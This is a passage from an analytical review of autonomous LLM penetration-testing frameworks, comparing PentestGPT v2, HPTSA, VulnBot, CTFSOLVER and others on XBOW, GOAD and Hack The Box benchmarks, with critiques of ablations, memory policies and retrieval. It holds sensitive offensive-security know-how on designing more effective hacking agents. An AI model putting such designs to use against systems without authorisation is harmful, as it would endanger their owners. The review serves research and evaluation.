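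The caption of the results table gives all scores as means over three trials, but according to the paper's text, 91% is the best of three and the mean is 89%. For GPT-5.2, the best result was 85% and the mean was 83%. This two-point difference is negligible beside a 30-point lead, but it matters in comparisons with closer competitors.

The account of the 13 machines is also inconsistent about how many are hard. Deng and colleagues write that v2 solved both hard machines, Joker and Falafel, but they also rate PlayerTwo, which it did not solve, as hard. The original benchmark had only two hard machines.

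The earlier systems were also at a disadvantage because Deng and colleagues ran them with their default settings and original tool connections. They acknowledge that the systems' developers might have gotten better results by tuning them. On GOAD, they left out Cochise, a framework built for Active Directory, because they considered the comparison uneven. The result of at most two hosts for earlier systems therefore excludes the earlier system best suited to that target.

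GOAD is a small test, with only five hosts, so each one changes the score by 20 percentage points. The v2 agent captured the same four hosts in all three trials, so the result wasn't a lucky run, but the trials do little to show that it would do as well on another network. The remaining host was the domain controller at the root of the forest, one of the most valuable targets in the lab. The agent found a way to attack it but ran out of tokens before finishing.

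Longer targets also took far more model calls and cost far more. With GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning, the median XBOW challenge took 12 calls and cost $0.18, a machine took 87 calls and cost $4.20, and GOAD took 234 calls over about three hours and cost $28.50.

Deng and colleagues also entered v2, using Opus 4.1, in a Hack The Box season from May to August 2025. The 13 machines were new and had no public solutions, so memorised answers are a much smaller concern than on the older benchmark. The agent solved all eight easy and medium machines and two of the three hard ones, but neither of the two rated "Insane", the highest difficulty. It finished in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants. This is good evidence that the whole system could handle unfamiliar machines, but no other agent ran alongside it, so we can't tell how much the difficulty index helped.

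### What each part contributed

On the 13 machines, v2 explored an average of 7.8 branches, compared with 3.2 for the original PentestGPT, and it changed direction after about five steps instead of 12.

On Falafel, both systems obtained a hash of the administrator's password. The original PentestGPT tried 47 times to crack it and never found another way in. The v2 agent also tried cracking it, but as failures raised the index, it started looking for alternatives, and its knowledge base supplied a document about a flaw that made cracking unnecessary. The planner prompted the change of direction, but the crucial idea came from the knowledge base. The original agent's failure could therefore count as either poor planning or missing knowledge, which shows how hard it can be to sort runs into the two types.

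To measure the contributions more systematically, Deng and colleagues started with GPT-5.2 in a simple terminal-based agent and added the parts of v2 one at a time:

| Version | XBOW challenges solved | Machines solved (of 13) | GOAD hosts captured (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent with a terminal | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Adding the tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Adding the difficulty index and tree search | 77% | 11 | 3 |
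| Adding the memory system | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tool layer gave the largest single improvement on XBOW and none on GOAD, which fits the diagnosis that short tasks depend on tools and long ones on planning. Deng and colleagues chose XBOW to isolate tool-related failures, but planning and memory together added 17 points there, more than the tool layer's 14. Either short challenges involve more planning than the team assumed, or good planning also helps an agent recover from tool errors.

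The 14 points credited to the tool layer are the combined effect of the typed interfaces, the skills and the knowledge base. The knowledge base may not have contributed much, since Peng and colleagues found that several other frameworks scored higher without their knowledge bases. The results also depend on the order in which Deng and colleagues added the components. If they had added the memory system first, it might have accounted for some of the improvement now credited to the search.

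The PentestGPT v2 paper also reports that planning failures fell from 58% to 27%. The ablation records completed targets but not causes of failure, so it can't show which part of v2 reduced planning failures.

The ablation also does not test the difficulty index by itself, because it adds the index and the tree search in the same step. Deng and colleagues conclude that difficulty guidance helps beyond the tree structure alone, but testing this would require a version that has the tree without the index.

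The closest evidence comes from the tuning experiments, which used GPT-4o and 30 recorded runs on retired Hack The Box machines. The system completed 68.4% of sub-tasks without the difficulty penalty in the selection rule, 73.8% with the chosen penalty of 0.5, and 69.8% with a penalty of 1.0. This suggests a modest benefit, but Deng and colleagues picked the value that did best on these same runs, which may exaggerate the improvement. The comparison also changed only the penalty, not the index's role in choosing between attack and reconnaissance.

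The exact weights in the index seem to matter little. Weighting all four measurements equally produced 71.2%, 2.6 points less than the chosen weights did. Deng and colleagues say they tried 256 combinations of weights that add up to 1, but the values they list allow only 44 such combinations.

### How good are the difficulty estimates?

*H* is the measurement most open to error because the model has to predict how many steps remain. Deng and colleagues checked these predictions on 50 runs from a separate installation of GOAD, again using GPT-4o. The model was off by 4.2 steps on average, a large error for attacks of five to ten chained steps. It was much better at ranking branches, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between predicted and actual step counts.

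This is why v2 rescales the estimates. Rescaling keeps their order but discards the size of the differences. Two branches estimated at five and six steps receive *H* values of 0 and 1, as do two branches estimated at three and 30. A one-step difference, well within the model's usual error, can therefore change the index by 0.3, which is the gap between the thresholds for attacking and for gathering more information.

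The pilot supports using the estimates to compare branches on a network like GOAD, but it supports the fixed thresholds less strongly. Because it used the same lab design as the main evaluation, it doesn't show that the estimates would rank branches as well on other networks.

### Outside checks

No independent team appears to have published a rerun of v2. The most useful outside comparison is *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026), which tested ordinary coding agents on XBOW without a penetration-testing framework. OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.2, solved 84 of the 104 challenges in one pass and 82 in another, an average of 79.8%.

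Dhakal and colleagues compare this with v2's 85% for the same model and calculate that v2 leads by 5.2 points. But 85% was v2's best run, and its mean of 83% gives a lead of 3.2 points. On their scale, systems up to five points apart are practically comparable. Codex solved 92 challenges (88.5%) in at least one of its two passes.

Codex's average is also about 26 points higher than the 54% Deng and colleagues recorded for their simple agent with GPT-5.2. The experiments differed in other ways too. For example, Dhakal and colleagues had to repair about 40 of the targets, and they set their own spending limits. Still, the size of the gap suggests that the ablation started from a weak agent. Some of the 14 points the tool layer added may reflect abilities that a good coding agent already has.

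Codex did even better with the newer GPT-5.5, solving 96 challenges (92.3%) in each pass. A general-purpose agent with a newer model therefore scored slightly higher on average than v2's best run. This weakens the case for v2 on short web challenges, but it doesn't contradict the claim that better models alone won't fix planning on long attacks, because Dhakal and colleagues tested only XBOW.

PentestGPT v2's median cost per XBOW challenge was 18 cents, while Codex with GPT-5.2 cost an average of 49 cents. These figures don't show which system is cheaper, because a few expensive failures can raise an average considerably while barely affecting a median. Codex's failed attempts cost $1.43 on average, and its successful ones 25 cents.

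A later framework, NeuroSploit, reportedly did better than v2 on GOAD. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) reports that it took control of all three domains in 134 minutes with Claude Opus 4.8, starting from an ordinary user account supplied in advance. This was also a developer's own test, and it used a newer model, so it neither confirms nor refutes the v2 results.

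Installing the current PentestGPT wouldn't reproduce the results either. Deng and colleagues mention neither a difficulty index nor a tree search in the project's main description, and they keep the XBOW test code outside the product. Anyone trying to replicate the results would have to start from the separate code they released with the 2026 paper under the name Excalibur.

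## Dividing the work among several agents

PentestGPT v2 uses a single agent, with ordinary code directing its search. Many other frameworks divide the work among several agents. These agents usually run on the same backbone model, so adding agents doesn't add security knowledge. Any advantage has to come from how the framework distributes information, instructions and attempts.

### What a team can gain and lose

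One argument for several agents concerns the amount of text the model has to read. An agent working alone sends its whole history to the model at every step, so each step costs more than the last. In an example from Peng and colleagues, the model reads about 10,000 tokens per round early in a test and 40,000 later on, with each round adding another 1,000. If an agent starts with *c* tokens and each step adds *d*, then over *n* steps the model reads

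*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens. With *c* = 10,000 and *d* = 1,000, a 60-step test takes 2.37 million tokens. Three agents that each do 20 steps from a fresh start need only 1.17 million, or 1.25 million if the second and third agents also carry a 2,000-token summary of the earlier work.

Separate agents can also have specialised instructions and tools. Most frameworks define each agent's role in a prompt, but long role descriptions use up context, and the model may stop following them as the context fills. A few frameworks, such as xOffense, train a model for its role instead. Peng and colleagues consider trained roles more stable, though training requires suitable data and must be repeated whenever the role changes.

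Finally, several agents can pursue different ideas at the same time, and one agent's failed attempts don't clutter another's context.

Dividing the work creates problems when agents pass messages to each other. The 2,000-token summary in the example replaces ten times as much evidence, and the agent writing it has to guess what the next one will need. It may leave out an odd error message that looks trivial during reconnaissance but turns out to be essential for exploitation. Agents can also give each other conflicting advice, or do the same job twice because their duties are unclear. A single agent avoids these problems because it has the full history, at least until that history outgrows its context window.

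### A fixed order or a manager

In some frameworks, the agents always work in the same order. ARACNE, for example, has a planner that writes a task, an interpreter that turns it into commands, and a summariser that reports the results to the planner. Peng and colleagues note that a fixed order narrows the model's choices and makes its behaviour more stable. But an early mistake can pass down the whole chain if no component checks for it.

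In other frameworks, a manager decides which agent works next. PTFusion's manager chooses between a reconnaissance agent and an attack agent, while AutoPentest's supervisor picks a specialist for each task in the planner's list. A manager can return to reconnaissance after a failed attack, which a strict chain can't do. However, the manager has to follow the entire test, so it can build up the long context that the team was supposed to avoid. If it misjudges the situation, it can send every other agent in the wrong direction.

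Two well-known open-source frameworks, CAI and PentAGI, also use specialised agents. In CAI, one agent can hand control to another, and users can configure the team to work as a chain, a hierarchy or a group of equals. PentAGI has a main agent that delegates research, programming and tool use to specialists. Neither was among the 13 frameworks in the Peng comparison.

### HPTSA: a manager and six specialists

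Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, introduced one of the earliest teams with a manager. Their earlier single agent had found it hard to give up on one type of web flaw and try another. In HPTSA, short for hierarchical planning and task-specific agents, each specialist tries only one approach and the manager handles the switching:

1. A planner explores the website and decides which pages and types of flaw deserve attention.
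2. A team manager chooses a specialist and gives it instructions.
3. The specialist works in a ReAct loop, using a browser, a terminal and file tools.
4. The manager reads what happened. It can run the same specialist again with better instructions or pass the information to a different one.

Four of the six specialists each cover one type of web flaw, one operates the vulnerability scanner ZAP, and one is a general web-hacking agent. The researchers gave each specialist its own prompt and five or six hand-collected documents.

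In one test on a content management system, the manager ran three specialists three times each. One specialist stopped too early on its first run, found an unintended flaw on its second and exploited the target flaw on its third. Another failed all three times. The manager then gave the last specialist a narrower assignment, focused on the administration area that the others had explored, and it succeeded on its first run. Fang and colleagues credit the agents with combining information from separate runs.

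The benchmark contained 15 flaws in open-source web software, although the paper's tables list only 14. All became public in 2024, after the training cutoff of GPT-4 Turbo, the model the agents used. Although the flaws were already public, the paper's title calls them "zero-day" vulnerabilities because the agents received no description of them. The researchers ran each system five times per flaw and checked the logs by hand.

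| System | Flaws exploited at least once | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 agent, no description | About 20% | About 7% |
| HPTSA | 53% | 33% |
| HPTSA without documents | 33% | About 8% |
| HPTSA with a generic agent instead of specialists | 27% | About 8% |
| Single GPT-4 agent, given the description | About 73% | – |

The HPTSA row comes directly from the paper, and the other rows are calculated from the ratios and differences it reports. The drops of 20% and 27% in the ablations must be percentage points, because no other reading gives whole numbers of flaws. The number of flaws falls from eight to five without the documents and to four without the specialists.

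Fang and colleagues conclude that the team needs both its specialists and their documents. But without the documents, the team succeeded in about 8% of its runs, hardly more than the single agent. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the documents, which a single agent could also have used. The ablations don't test this possibility because they don't include a single agent with the full set of documents.

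These results are historical, and Fang and colleagues revised them in a later version of the paper. They lowered HPTSA's overall success rate from 33% to 18% and reported an average cost of $4.39 per run and $24.40 per success. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had no successes in the same framework.

Specialists also couldn't help when no agent found the vulnerable part of the application. HPTSA missed one flaw in a part of the application that wasn't mentioned on the website. The general agent was available for flaws outside the other specialists' areas, but it never found the right address.

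### VulnBot: a chain of three roles

In *VulnBot*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) arranged the agents in a fixed order. They had first studied why two Llama models failed on AutoPenBench's teaching tasks, and found that lost context caused 86 of 203 failures. They expected that passing work between agents would also lose information at every handover, so they reduced the usual five phases of a penetration test to three: reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation.

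Each phase has its own role and tools, and all three follow the same procedure:

1. The planner uses the findings of the previous role to draw up the phase's task graph.
2. It writes detailed instructions for the next task, and a generator turns them into a command.
3. The executor runs the command in a terminal. If the output is longer than 8,000 characters, a model extracts the important parts.
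4. The planner judges whether the task succeeded and updates the graph.
5. At the end of the phase, a summariser writes a message for the next role. It describes the main findings and any access the team has already gained.

The last item in that message matters because the next role otherwise wouldn't know which account or machine it was working from.

Kong and colleagues compared VulnBot with the same models working alone and with an automated version of PentestGPT. Each system attempted AutoPenBench's 33 tasks five times:

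| Backbone model and system | Tasks completed (of 33) | Sub-tasks completed at least once (of 210) | Sub-tasks over all runs (of 1,050) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B alone | 3 | 103 | 260 |
| With PentestGPT | 3 | 84 | 181 |
| With VulnBot | 10 | 145 | 524 |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 2 | 94 | 332 |
| With PentestGPT | 2 | 73 | 239 |
| With VulnBot | 6 | 125 | 465 |

VulnBot roughly doubled the larger model's sub-task total over all runs. Its best-known result, 10 of 33 tasks or 30%, evidently counts tasks it completed at least once, and it was less reliable across individual runs. Of 165 runs, Kong and colleagues count nine that ended in reconnaissance, 32 in scanning, 105 in exploitation and 19 in success, a success rate of only 11.5%. Llama working alone succeeded in seven runs, about 4%.

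The chain usually got as far as exploitation and then failed. The limit of only five steps per role may partly explain this. In an earlier test by Gioacchini and colleagues, GPT-4o completed seven of the 33 tasks without VulnBot, but with two to four times as many steps.

The ablation used the 11 real-world tasks and the larger Llama model. The full system completed 55 sub-tasks. It completed 37 without the task graph, 32 without specialised roles and 27 without the summariser, and in all three cases it no longer finished any task. Llama alone had completed 29 of the same sub-tasks, so without the summariser to pass on findings, the chain did slightly worse than the model by itself. This shows how much a fixed chain depends on its messages, although the drop was probably larger because the other components were designed to receive those findings.

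### CTFSOLVER: one explorer, many attempts

The agents in CTFSOLVER exchange far fewer messages. According to Peng and colleagues, the framework first gathers information about the whole website and then tries several possible attacks at once:

1. An explorer visits the pages, while another agent extracts details such as usernames and access tokens.
2. Ordinary code checks every page against a small library of scripts for known vulnerabilities. If one matches, an exploitation agent tries to get the flag.
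3. Otherwise, a planning agent uses the page's contents to propose several leads, each naming a type of flaw the page might have.
4. The framework starts several identical agents and gives each a different lead. Each works in its own ReAct loop for up to 30 rounds.
5. When one agent finds the flag, the framework stops the others.

The attacking agents have the same tools and instructions, so they have no separate roles to mix up. They don't have to agree on a plan, and an agent that follows a wrong lead wastes only its own rounds. Peng and colleagues describe this phase as more like several independent agents than a closely coordinated team.

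The token counts support the argument for separate contexts. On the medium challenges it solved, CTFSOLVER averaged 111 model calls and 1.54 million tokens. XBow-Competition, a single agent, averaged 47 calls and 1.52 million tokens. Each CTFSOLVER call therefore used about 14,000 tokens on average, compared with 33,000 for XBow-Competition. The two systems solved somewhat different sets of challenges, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

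CTFSOLVER was also fast, although its published times are inconsistent. Peng and colleagues report an average of 141 seconds for its successful runs on easy challenges in one table and 324 seconds in another, both with the same backbone model. Both averages are much shorter than LuaN1aoAgent's 54 minutes.

### The ranking in the Peng comparison

With the same backbone model and targets, the 13 frameworks scored as follows:

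| Framework | How it worked in practice | Points (of 130) |
|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | Explorer and parallel attackers | 88 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | Several agents sharing two graphs | 83 |
| XBow-Competition | Single agent | 77 |
| SickHackShark | Several agents sharing notes | 77 |
| Tinyctfer | Single agent | 68 |
| CyberStrikeAI | Single agent | 55 |
| newmapta | Several agents | 54 |
| H-Pentest | Several agents, including three planners | 48 |
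| Cruiser | Decision, reflection and communication agents | 42 |
| CHYing | Planner, main agent and two executors | 40 |
| sub-agent-autopt | Planner and executor | 32 |
| VulnBot | Chain of three roles | 27 |
| PentestGPT, automated | Modules sharing a task tree | 18 |

Three of the top six worked as single agents, though two of these had a second agent in their code. XBow-Competition never called its programming assistant, and CyberStrikeAI's context never grew long enough to start its summariser.

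The three single-agent systems averaged 67 points and the other ten averaged 51. But teams took the top two places and tied for third, so the averages don't show that a single agent is generally better. Two of the single-agent systems build on commercial coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, which scored about as well without a penetration-testing framework. CyberStrikeAI, the only one of the three written from scratch, scored one point more than newmapta. The quality of the underlying software may explain the higher average just as well as the number of agents does.

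The logs are more informative than the averages because they show how particular teams went wrong. H-Pentest had three planners: one for overall strategy, one for adjustments during the test and one for improving individual attacks. The executor could receive advice from all three at the same stage. Sometimes their suggestions conflicted, and sometimes the executor followed one planner too closely and neglected the others.

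CHYing had one executor agent for writing scripts and another for using security tools in a container. The main agent used the script writer by default and rarely called the other, so the system made little use of its security tools. A single agent that could do both jobs would at least have had those tools available at every step.

In other systems, agents failed to pass on what they had learned. The failure reports in sub-agent-autopt, for example, were uninformative. Cruiser's communication agent checked for findings to share only once every six rounds and looked only at the current message, so it missed most of what happened in between. CHYing's agents communicated in templated prose, and Peng and colleagues found that facts and the connections between them were gradually lost over many exchanges. LuaN1aoAgent avoided much of this problem because its agents read and edited the same two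 graphs instead of describing their findings to each other.

CTFSOLVER needed few messages after exploration, so there were few opportunities for such mistakes. Peng and colleagues attribute its high score to this lack of conflict and to the range of leads it covered. The explanation is convincing, but they didn't test it by running CTFSOLVER with only one attacking agent.

CTFSOLVER's lead over LuaN1aoAgent also depends on two challenges. It earned four points on a challenge for which its library contained a ready-made script, and it could no longer solve that challenge when its knowledge base was removed. It earned another three points on a challenge that required combining two flaws. One of its agents had uploaded a file, and another, stuck on a different flaw, used that clue to work out how to combine the two. Peng and colleagues consider this success a coincidence. Without those seven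 points, CTFSOLVER would have scored 81, two fewer than LuaN1aoAgent.

### Building up a team one part at a time

The frameworks in the Peng comparison differ in so many ways that comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of adding an agent. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs: A Second Look*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested that effect more directly by starting with one agent and adding others while keeping the backbone model, tools and basic instructions the same.

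The simplest version was an executor that explored the target, made a plan and carried it out. The next version added an evaluator, which read the executor's reason for each action before it ran. If the reason seemed poor, the evaluator blocked the action and suggested an improvement, up to three times per action. Because the evaluator couldn't see the full history, it could reject a bad step but couldn't judge whether the steps made sense together. The last version added a planner with a reconnaissance component. The planner examined the target first and gave its plan to both the executor and the evaluator.

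The researchers chose 30 XBOW challenges (ten easy, 16 medium and four hard) covering 14 types of flaw. They solved all of them by hand so they could check the agents' reasoning. They then ran each version with GPT-5 three times per challenge, allowing up to 50 steps per run.

| Measure | Executor | With evaluator | With evaluator and planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once (of 30) | 19 | 19 | 19 |
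| Solved in all three runs (of 30) | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Successful runs (of 90) | 45 | 50 | 53 |
| Average steps | 31.6 | 28.8 | 24.1 |
| Average cost | $0.90 | $0.64 | $0.59 |
| Average time | 5.6 minutes | 13.3 minutes | 15.4 minutes |

The extra agents didn't increase the number of challenges the system could solve, but they made it succeed more consistently. The difference of eight successful runs is probably not just luck. The executor had mixed results on seven challenges and the full team on three, so chance would typically change the difference by only about three runs.

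The team also cost less despite having more agents, because it took fewer steps. The step counts exclude the evaluator's calls, which help explain why the average time nearly tripled.

The executor wasted steps in some of the logged runs. In one, it confirmed a flaw at step 9 but then checked unrelated addresses and didn't get the flag until step 22. In another, it found a way past the website's filter by step 31, abandoned it, and spent much of the remaining run searching image files for the flag. The full team was better at following a promising lead. It also gave up earlier when its plan failed, after about 40 steps on average.

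The planner brought the largest improvement in the number of steps, while the evaluator accounted for five of the eight extra successful runs and most of the cost savings. Bouchari and colleagues conclude that the planner brought the largest improvement overall, but their results support this only for the number of steps. The order in which the components were added may have affected these shares, and the researchers didn't test a planner without an evaluator.

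The planner identified the right flaw in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the team solved 19 of those. Three of the four it failed to exploit required a web browser, which the agents didn't have, so adding another agent with the same tools wouldn't have helped. The team also couldn't perform attacks that require several simultaneous actions, because its agents took turns.

Switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 made a much larger difference than adding agents. The executor solved 9 challenges with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5.

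### Dividing the work or adding attempts

A team often gets more attempts than the single agent it competes with, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean dividing the work helped. In the HPTSA example, one run of the team included nine runs by specialists. But extra attempts alone probably don't explain HPTSA's advantage, because the single GPT-4 agent exploited about 20% of the flaws at least once in five runs, while HPTSA succeeded in 33% of its individual runs. The specialists' documents could still account for much of that difference.

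Dividing leads among agents has a clearer theoretical advantage over repeating the same attempt. Suppose a website has *m* plausible leads, only one of which is right, and an agent given the right lead succeeds with probability *q*. An agent that picks one lead at random and sticks with it succeeds with probability *q*/*m*, which replaces *p* in the formula for pass@*k*.

With five leads and *q* = 0.8, a single run succeeds 16% of the time, and five runs succeed at least once 58% of the time. If five agents each take a different lead, the chance rises to 80%, because no two choose the same wrong lead. CTFSOLVER divides its work this way. The benefit is smaller when a single agent is good at abandoning bad leads, and it disappears if the right lead isn't on the list.

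In tests by Bouchari and colleagues, a single run of the executor solved 15 challenges on average, while one run of the full team solved 17.7, at $0.59 per challenge. Judging by the published counts, two executor runs would together solve about 17.3, at around $1.80 per challenge. The team was therefore roughly as effective as two executor runs, at a third of the price. But the two runs could be done in parallel and finish in under six minutes on average, while the team needed more than 15.

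For short web challenges, the best-supported reason to divide the work is to make success cheaper and more consistent. That requires clear duties and reliable messages, which a team can easily lack, as the lower half of the Peng ranking shows. The evidence that a team can solve challenges that repeated single-agent runs cannot is much weaker, since in the study by Bouchari and colleagues the executor alone solved as many challenges over three runs as the full team did.

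## What the agent remembers and what it looks up

Teams of agents lose findings when they pass messages. A single agent can lose them too, because its context window may not hold everything from a long test, so every framework needs rules for what the model sees again at later steps. Many frameworks also search a knowledge base for outside information. Peng and colleagues consider memory management the main factor separating the frameworks they tested, but they found little benefit from most of the knowledge bases.

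### Why the context window fills up

Much of the text in a penetration test comes from tools. A directory scan lists every address it finds, a web page arrives with its source code, and a failed command can print a long error message. Vangeli, Brynielsson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context Relay for Long-Running Penetration-Testing Agents* that exploration and failed attempts fill the context window and make the agent's decisions worse. The instructions for using tools also take up space, usually about 7,000 tokens in SickHackShark.

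A larger context window solves only part of the problem, because a model can overlook an early finding even when all the text fits. It may then repeat work or misjudge the target.

*APT-Agent* (2026) describes a framework with a module that eliminates redundant actions. The framework succeeded in 59 of 70 attempts with the module and 46 without it. On one target, extracting the data took an average of three rounds with the module and 52 without it.

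### One early clue under five policies

Suppose an agent reads a web page at step 3, and its source code mentions an unused folder. The agent has no use for this yet, so it spends the next 17 steps trying to get past a login form. At step 21, it finds a flaw that lets it open files, but only if it can name the folder. Each step adds two messages, an action and a result, with 1,000 tokens between them. What the model sees at step 22 depends on the framework's memory policy:

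| Policy | What remains of the clue at step 22 |
|---|---|
| Keep the whole history | The original page, followed by 18 steps of later text |
| Keep the last ten messages | Nothing, because the messages go back only to step 17 |
| Summarise at 6,400 tokens | Whatever survived three summaries |
| Write notes | Nothing, unless the model asks to read its notes |
| Re-insert findings | A note about the folder, included in every prompt since step 3 |

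The last two policies also require the agent to record the clue in the first place, when it still looks unimportant.

XBow-Competition, CyberStrikeAI and newmapta keep every message in the context and compress it only when it grows too long. This preserves every detail, and Peng and colleagues consider it one reason such frameworks do well on easy challenges. CTFSOLVER has no compression, but the 30-round limit on its attacking agents usually keeps the context short.

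**Keeping only recent messages.** CHYing cuts its history to the last ten messages. This is fast and needs no extra model call, but it assumes that old information is no longer useful. *Slipstream* (2026) calls this assumption brittle for long tasks, where a seemingly incidental detail may matter later. In the Peng comparison, CHYing kept repeating earlier actions on complex challenges, and Peng and colleagues attribute this to the lost history.

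Some frameworks cut individual tool results instead. When a result exceeds 30,000 characters, AutoPentest keeps only the first and last 3,000, so it immediately loses any clue in the middle. EnIGMA, a framework for capture-the-flag challenges, saves long results to a file and gives the model instructions for opening it. This preserves the details, but the model must open the file to see them.

**Summarising at a threshold.** Here the framework lets the context grow to a limit and then replaces old material with a summary. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gives a general definition. Let *c*′ be the current context plus the latest action and result, |*c*′| its length and *B* the limit. The next context is

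*c*′ if |*c*′| ≤ *B*, and *C*(*c*′) if |*c*′| > *B*,

where *C* is the component that compresses the text. After a compression, the new text is the only history available to the agent and to the next compression. If one summary omits a clue, later summaries can't restore it.

The limit therefore determines how many times a clue has to survive being summarised. In the invented run, suppose each summary is 1,500 tokens long and the limit is 6,400 tokens. The framework then summarises after steps 7, 12 and 17. If each summary has an independent 90% chance of keeping the clue, the clue has a 0.9³, or 73%, chance of reaching step 22. A 60-step run would need 11 summaries, and the clue's chance of reaching the end would fall to 31%. With a limit of 50,000 tokens, the same run would need only one summary.

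H-Pentest limits its history to 6,400 tokens, fewer than SickHackShark's tool instructions take up. Peng and colleagues are inconsistent about how the limit works, saying in one passage that H-Pentest keeps only the latest 6,400 tokens and in another that an agent summarises the history once it passes that length. Either way, the framework discarded details before the agent could tell whether they mattered, and its performance dropped quickly on harder challenges.

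XBow-Competition and Tinyctfer use the compression built into Kimi CLI and Claude Code. This compression usually ran only on hard challenges, started well before the context window was full, and kept the most recent rounds word for word alongside the summary. Peng and colleagues consider this a better balance, but they didn't test different limits within the same framework. CHYing and H-Pentest also had the coordination problems described earlier, so their low scores can't be attributed to memory alone.

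A summary does less damage if the agent can recover the original text. In the system described in *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), the agent decides when to summarise. The framework stores the original messages and numbers each summary, so the agent can use the number to look up exact details such as program output or code it wrote earlier.

Tinyctfer gives the model separate tools for writing and reading notes. The model wrote notes often, but Peng and colleagues found only two logs in which it read them. In one, it read them in the final round to summarise the test, and in the other, the notes misled it into repeatedly trying the same kind of attack. CHYing also had a tool for saving successful findings, but its code never made the tool available to any agent. Optional lookup of stored messages could fail in the same way if the model rarely uses it.

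SickHackShark prompts the model to record important findings, and ordinary code puts these notes back into the context before every model call, so the model doesn't have to look them up. The framework can then delete most of the old history at 50,000 tokens while keeping the notes and open tasks. LuaN1aoAgent's causal graph and PentestGPT v2's fact store also return selected findings to the model.

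The notes need not add many tokens. Including 2,000 tokens of notes in each of 60 calls adds 120,000 tokens, about 5% of the 2.37 million that the single agent in the earlier example reads. SickHackShark used an unusually large number of tokens, but Peng and colleagues attribute this mainly to its long tool instructions and to report files that the agent kept reading back into its context.

### Did better memory help with a chained attack?

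The best test of these policies in the Peng comparison is a medium-difficulty challenge in which the agent must combine a file upload with a second flaw. Each of the 15 systems attempted it twice. In ten of the 30 runs, the agent did not find all the flaws. In another 11, it found them but never tried to combine them. In four, it tried to combine them but did not get the flag, and in the remaining five it succeeded.

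SickHackShark succeeded in one of its two runs. The flaws it had found stayed in its context, so it could combine them later. In the other run, it completed the central part of the attack but had uploaded a test string that looked like a flag. When the website displayed the string, the agent mistook it for the real flag and stopped.

LuaN1aoAgent also succeeded once. In its failed run, it recognised that it needed to combine the flaws, but it had wrongly identified the website's programming language early on. A mistake like this can misdirect every later step if it stays in the agent's memory.

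Peng and colleagues' results don't clearly support their conclusion that explicit records give a framework a stable ability to combine flaws. The two plain coding agents had no special store for findings, yet each got one success and one incomplete combination, the same result as SickHackShark. After the researchers switched the backbone model to Claude Opus 4.6, three single-agent frameworks without an effective store of this kind also solved the challenge consistently. Explicit records probably help a weaker model keep track of a long attack, but these runs can't show how much.

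### How PentestAgent looks things up

A memory system can only return information the agent has already seen. If researchers disclosed a flaw after the backbone model's training ended, the framework has to look up the details. It usually does this through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt.

One way to find passages is to compare their meaning with that of a query. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the program ranks passages by

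*q* · *d* / (|*q*| |*d*|),

where *q* is the query's vector and *d* the passage's. A score near 1 means that the vectors point in almost the same direction. VulnBot searches this way through security manuals cut into 750-word pieces, and then a second model ranks the results again.

Similarity search can find useful passages that use different words from the query. However, PentestGPT reports that this kind of search has trouble distinguishing texts that differ only in small details, such as a version number. Exact matching by product name and version avoids this problem, but it finds nothing if the scan and the knowledge base use different names for the same product.

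Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PentestAgent*, built a framework around retrieval, which they first released in 2024. It works as follows:

1. A reconnaissance agent scans the target and saves a description of its software in a database.
2. A search agent takes the product names from the database and searches the web and vulnerability databases for known flaws.
3. A language model extracts the affected versions from each result, along with terms for a more specific search.
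4. The search agent uses those terms to find exploit code. The model checks whether the code is really an exploit and what it needs to run.
5. The framework organises the results as a tree, with products at the top, their flaws below them and the matching exploits at the bottom.
6. A planning agent looks up the target's software and suggests an order in which to try the exploits.
7. An execution agent determines what information each exploit needs, retrieves it from the first database, runs the exploit and tries to fix any errors.

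PentestAgent uses retrieval for both outside knowledge and memory, since the execution agent can look up what the reconnaissance agent found.

The main benchmark had 67 Vulhub targets, 50 of them easy. Shen and colleagues report success rates of 74.2% with GPT-4 and 60.6% with GPT-3.5. These match 49 and 40 successes out of 66, so one target seems to be missing from the results. PentestAgent was also tested on 11 Hack The Box machines, nine of them easy, and gained initial access to six. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

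PentestAgent's results don't show how much retrieval contributed. The ablation compares backbone models but doesn't include a version without retrieval. Shen and colleagues report that PentestAgent was faster overall than the original PentestGPT, but PentestGPT needed a person to run its commands, so that comparison doesn't isolate retrieval either. Vulhub's known vulnerabilities also suit PentestAgent's design, and the framework did much worse on PentestEval's multi-step scenarios.

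Some of PentestAgent's failures began before the search, when it identified a web server but missed a vulnerable component running on it. The search agent then had the wrong product name and could not find the relevant exploit, however good its sources were.

### Removing the knowledge base

Peng and colleagues tested the effect of outside knowledge more directly by removing the knowledge bases from six frameworks and repeating their comparison. The numbers of successful runs below follow from the published scores, and each framework had 44 runs with its knowledge base and 44 without:

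| Framework | Points with | Points without | Successful runs with | Successful runs without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 | 17 | 24 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | 83 | 90 | 30 | 32 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 55 | 61 | 23 | 25 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 | 20 | 20 |
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 | 34 | 32 |
| XBow-Competition | 77 | 71 | 30 | 28 |

Four of the six frameworks scored higher without their knowledge bases, but most of the differences could be noise. LuaN1aoAgent's seven extra points came from one more success on an easy challenge and one more on a hard one. H-Pentest gained a success on a medium challenge and lost one on an easy challenge.

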